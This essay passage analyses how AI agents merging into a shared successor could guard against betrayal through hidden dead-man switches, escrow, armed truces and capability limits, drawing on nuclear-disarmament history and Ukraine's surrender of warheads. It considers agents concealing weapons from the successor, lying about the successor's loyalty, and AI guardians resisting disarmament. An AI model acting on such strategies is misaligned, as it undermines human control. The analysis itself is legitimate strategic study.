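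Another method is to shrink the deterrents as the gain from betrayal falls. As the probability that the successor would protect a victim, s, rises, each agent needs a smaller weapon, and once s reaches 0.8, it needs none. If the weapons are divisible, the agents could destroy them gradually as s rises without exposing anyone. But if s stopped rising at 0.75 and q was 0.8, each agent would have to keep a weapon with a D of 12.5 indefinitely. The agents would also have to agree on the value of s, and an agent that had corrupted the successor would have an incentive to say it was high.

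The agents could instead set their switches to expire, but if they knew when that would happen, they might start hoarding resources in advance. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a similar problem in deals between great powers to share the resources that advanced AI might make available. If both sides know that a deal will soon expire, they may race for the strongest bargaining position, and the deal may unravel.

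Keeping the expiry date secret helps a little. Suppose a switch has a 1 percent chance of expiring each day and gives no outward sign when it does. If D is 90 and q is 0.8 while the switch is active, the switch deters a partner that believes there is at least a 56 percent chance it is still active. Deterrence therefore lasts about 58 days. On average, the switch is active for only about 44 of those days, so the risk of an accident is about a quarter lower than if it stayed active for all 58.

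Bonds have the same weakness as switches that expire. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it put resources in escrow until a fixed date, it could wait to get them back and then attack. They suggest using an asset that could stay in escrow indefinitely while its owner went on using it, such as AI chips that the United States keeps in a country where it has little control and operates remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This might suit agents that keep running beside a successor, but an agent that shuts down has no further use for chips.

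### What a surviving deterrent costs

If the agents cannot find an acceptable way to disarm, the successor has to pursue their compromise under threat. Suppose two deterrents survive, each tying up resources worth 4, and the successor spends another 4 looking for each. The deterrents and the searches then use up 16 of the 20 that the merger gained, leaving 42 for each agent's goals instead of 50.

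Even an honest successor has good reason to search for the weapon, because an accidental firing could ruin everything it is trying to achieve. A switch with a 0.1 percent chance of misfiring each day will more likely than not misfire within two years. But searching looks like preparation for betrayal, and the owner may have set the switch to fire if anyone tampers with it.

The deterrent also depends on secrecy. A successor that knew where a weapon was and how it worked could probably disable it, so the owner has to withhold both facts. The successor must then plan without knowing about part of the world it controls. It might reroute a power line for some harmless reason and cut off the signal that keeps the dead-man switch from triggering.

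Anyone who still controls the trigger can veto the successor's decisions or demand a larger share of the compromise. A successor under threat therefore still has to spend resources on bargaining and enforcement, which Dai hoped a merger would avoid.

Those guarding a deterrent may also become an obstacle to giving it up. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, observe that entrenched nuclear establishments defend the status quo and make the weapons harder to control. An AI program designed to protect a deterrent whatever the consequences might likewise resist a later decision to destroy it, even if both original agents would have approved.

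### Merger or armed truce

Whether this still counts as a merger depends on who can fire the weapon. A switch whose firing conditions nobody can change constrains the successor roughly as a constitution constrains a government. But if part of the staple agent survives to decide when to fire, there are still at least two agents. They have an armed truce and jointly own the successor, which does much of their work.

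An armed truce may be the better outcome for a weak party. Suppose a strong agent would get 70 without an agreement and a weak one would get 10. A full merger would give the strong agent 80 and the weak one 20, but the weak agent would get nothing if the strong one betrayed it. A truce would waste half the gain from merging, giving them 75 and 15, but would reduce the risk of betrayal to 5 percent. The weak agent's expected payoff from the truce is 14.25, which is more than it can expect from a full merger if the merger's risk of betrayal is above about 29 percent. The strong agent would prefer a full merger, but if the weak agent refuses to disarm, the truce still gives the strong one 5 more than no agreement.

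The case for a truce is stronger if the parties dislike risk. In an example from Forethought, two great powers have equal chances of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so that every tenfold increase is equally valuable, a guaranteed 100 units is as good as the gamble. On the same assumption, even if a truce wasted 90 percent of the resources and left each power with 500, each would prefer it to a merger that was meant to give it 5,000 but carried more than about a 27 percent risk of leaving it with 1.

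The weak party is safe only as long as its weapon still works. Forethought argues that armed powers can keep cooperating if they can observe each other, care enough about the future and stay balanced as they grow, so that no single breach is decisive. But one side might secretly build up the technology it needs to break away. If the deal expires on a fixed date, a side that has become stronger by then can demand better terms.

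A truce might also turn into a merger gradually. Forethought gives the example of the European Union, whose early members combined functions such as trade policy and competition regulation over time, partly to make conflict harder to imagine. AI agents could start by sharing factories and give up their weapons much later, if at all.

### Why small arsenals can be unstable

The debate over the final stage of nuclear disarmament concerns a similar standoff. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, questions whether abolishing nuclear weapons would make the world safer than keeping some. Former nuclear powers would still know how to make them and could hide the materials. Schelling says that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator. In a crisis, he argues, each government would expect the others to rearm and would hurry to do so itself.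 The first to succeed could attack its rivals' facilities or demand their surrender. Governments would therefore keep plans ready for rearmament and pre-emptive attack, and any war could become nuclear.

Schelling thinks drastic reductions make sense, but criticises proposals to store warheads away from their missiles, including strategic escrow. An attacker could disable a separated weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the means of bringing them together.

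If the merging agents destroyed their weapons but kept the designs and some factories, they would have much the same problem, because any serious disagreement could start a race to rearm. A successor that controlled every factory would prevent such a race, because nobody else could build weapons.

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replies that Schelling exaggerates the power of a few bombs. He argues that destroying cities has never won a war and that small numbers of nuclear weapons are not especially good at defeating armies. In his view, governments would agree to disarm only if they accepted this. By then they would also have better relations and a system for responding quickly to violations with conventional forces. They would still have plans to rearm, but would weigh the consequences before acting on them. This reply is less reassuring for AI agents, because one weapon might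 decide a conflict between them and there may be no one except the successor to enforce their agreement.

According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Deterrence During Disarmament* (2011), a summary of a discussion of nuclear policy expert James Acton's book of the same name, Acton thinks an arsenal's size is not the most important influence on whether it can survive an attack. Even large arsenals could become unstable. A small number of American nuclear weapons probably helped to deter the Soviet Union from escalating during the Berlin Airlift of 1948–49. For such reasons, Acton concludes that most of the problems associated with small arsenals are not really caused by their size.

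Acton does not think small arsenals are always stable, though. Rearmament is probably the hardest problem, especially if a state wants nuclear weapons to offset a rival's stronger conventional forces. In a merger, an agent that had given up more factories than its partner might rearm for the same reason.

Better defences can also undermine a small arsenal. George Lewis, whose work Reppy and Kelleher cite, argues that unless states limit the spread of missile defences, deterrence will become unstable when the largest nuclear powers have fewer than 500 weapons each. In the earlier example, suppose better defences reduce each weapon's chance of surviving and reaching its target from 30 to 20 percent. An agent with ten weapons still has a q of 0.89, but for an agent with two, q falls from 0.51 to 0.36, which is too low to deter betrayal. The second agent would need to build a third weapon, which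 its partner might take as a sign of an attack.

A successor that keeps becoming more capable will probably keep improving its defences. A fixed deterrent would then grow weaker without anyone breaking the agreement, and its owner would have a reason to use it or renegotiate before it became useless.

Reppy and Kelleher argue that an arrangement stays stable over a long period only if disturbances set off reactions that restore the balance. Two agents with two weapons each have no such safeguard. If one loses a weapon in an accident, the other has more reason to attack, and the weakened agent has more reason to strike first.

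### Ukraine's surrender of Soviet warheads

Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for promises about its security, and Russia later invaded. Ukraine never had operational control of the weapons, so the case is not a simple warning against surrendering a deterrent.

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left more than 4,500 nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the third-largest arsenal in the world. The tactical weapons went to Russia by May 1992, even though Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, tried to suspend the transfers. About 1,900 strategic warheads remained, along with 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers.

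According to *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), only the Russian president had the equipment and codes to authorise a launch of the nuclear weapons left in Ukraine. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a "blocking button" to stop a launch, but it proved infeasible. He instead shared a spoken code with Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, the general who commanded the missile forces in Ukraine. Mikhtyuk was to refuse any Russian launch order unless he received the code, so Kravchuk's veto depended on the general's loyalty. Ukrainian personnel also had physical custody of the warheads. Ukraine could therefore obstruct their use or removal, but could not fire them.

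Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have broken the Russian codes and taken complete operational control of the nuclear weapons on its territory within 12 to 18 months. The historian Mariana Budjeryn, interviewed in Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), agrees that this was technically possible "with some effort". But the missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, too long for most targets in Russia. Ukraine also lacked the facilities to maintain and replace the warheads, and its economy was shrinking. Trying to take control would also have given Russia a reason to intervene before Ukraine succeeded.

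The weapons still gave Ukraine something to bargain with. In January 1994, it agreed to send the warheads to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel that reflected the value of their uranium. The United States agreed to pay for destroying the missiles, silos and bombers. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads reached Russia by June 1996.

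Ukraine had wanted stronger guarantees, but the memorandum specified no consequences for a breach. Its main new provision was that the signatories would consult each other if problems arose. Such a meeting took place in Paris on 5 March 2014, while Russian troops were taking over Crimea. According to Budjeryn, Russia's foreign minister was in the city but did not attend. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

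Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, argues that keeping the weapons would have cost Ukraine Western aid and partnerships. Budjeryn also thinks Ukraine was right to disarm. But Pifer adds that the outcome could have been different if leaders in Kyiv had seriously believed that Russia might invade.

Ukraine's experience is evidence of the danger of relying on promises from a party that remains powerful, though it is poor evidence of what happens when a country gives up a working deterrent. After the last warheads left Ukraine, Russia could still attack, and nobody had committed to a definite punishment if it did. The equivalent in a merger would be for one agent to disarm while the other kept its ability to attack.

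### Removing the power to exploit

The agents could instead make betrayal impossible, or at least much less useful. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. A state would act now to make it very difficult or impossible to exploit its rivals later, even if advanced AI would otherwise give it a decisive advantage.

In their formal model, a penalty for breaking a promise has to grow with the prize, as in the deterrence condition, but a state that has lost the ability to exploit its rivals cannot exploit them however large the prize. Spending money at the start to show good intentions does not solve the problem, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount to gain its rivals' trust and attack later.

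A completed merger is itself a kind of guarantee, because an agent that has deleted every copy of itself cannot betray anyone. Before the merger is complete, agents could limit what they or their successor can do. Patell and Guest distinguish between an AI that lacks a dangerous capability, such as designing a decisive weapon, and one that has the capability but reliably refuses to use it, even when its operator asks.

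The agents could also restrict their weapons. Patell and Guest borrow the idea of an "active shield" from the engineer Eric Drexler, meaning a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. It would have to detect an attack reliably even when its owner or an enemy was trying to deceive it, and designing a dead-man switch involves much the same problem. A simpler restriction would disable a missile if it entered forbidden territory, so the missile would only need to determine its location. The paperclip agent could protect the staple factories by restricting its missiles this way, but that would be worth little if most of its other weapons were unrestricted.

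Foreclosure guarantees are hard to verify, because the staple agent would have to confirm that the AI systems it knew about were harmless and that there were no others. The owner of a deterrent has an easier task, because it can demonstrate a weapon that exists. But foreclosure has a considerable advantage over a dead-man switch, because a capability that nobody has cannot be triggered by accident.

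An AI that cannot design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that help someone else design them. To rule this out, the agents might have to forbid so much research that their successor could no longer achieve much of what they wanted.

A guarantee must also survive changes to the successor. If the successor builds an improved version of itself, that version and every later one must keep the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that making an AI's behaviour this hard to change could be dangerous, because people may need to change its goals to prevent accidents. It could also lock in badly chosen principles. Merging agents would face the same risk if their compromise contained a mistake.

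An imperfect guarantee may still be useful. Patell and Guest expect that rivals who are unsure whether the United States would gain a decisive advantage, or want to exploit it, would need less reassurance than rivals who are certain. In the running example, suppose a guarantee has a 60 percent chance of holding, and an agent that attempts betrayal gets 40 if it holds and 90 if it fails. The agent expects 60 from betrayal, compared with 50 from an honest merger. If retaliation follows any attempt and has a q of 0.8, a D of 12.5 is enough to deter betrayal, compared with 50 without the guarantee. If the guarantee has an 80 percent chance of holding, the agent expects to gain nothing from betrayal even when the victim has no weapon.
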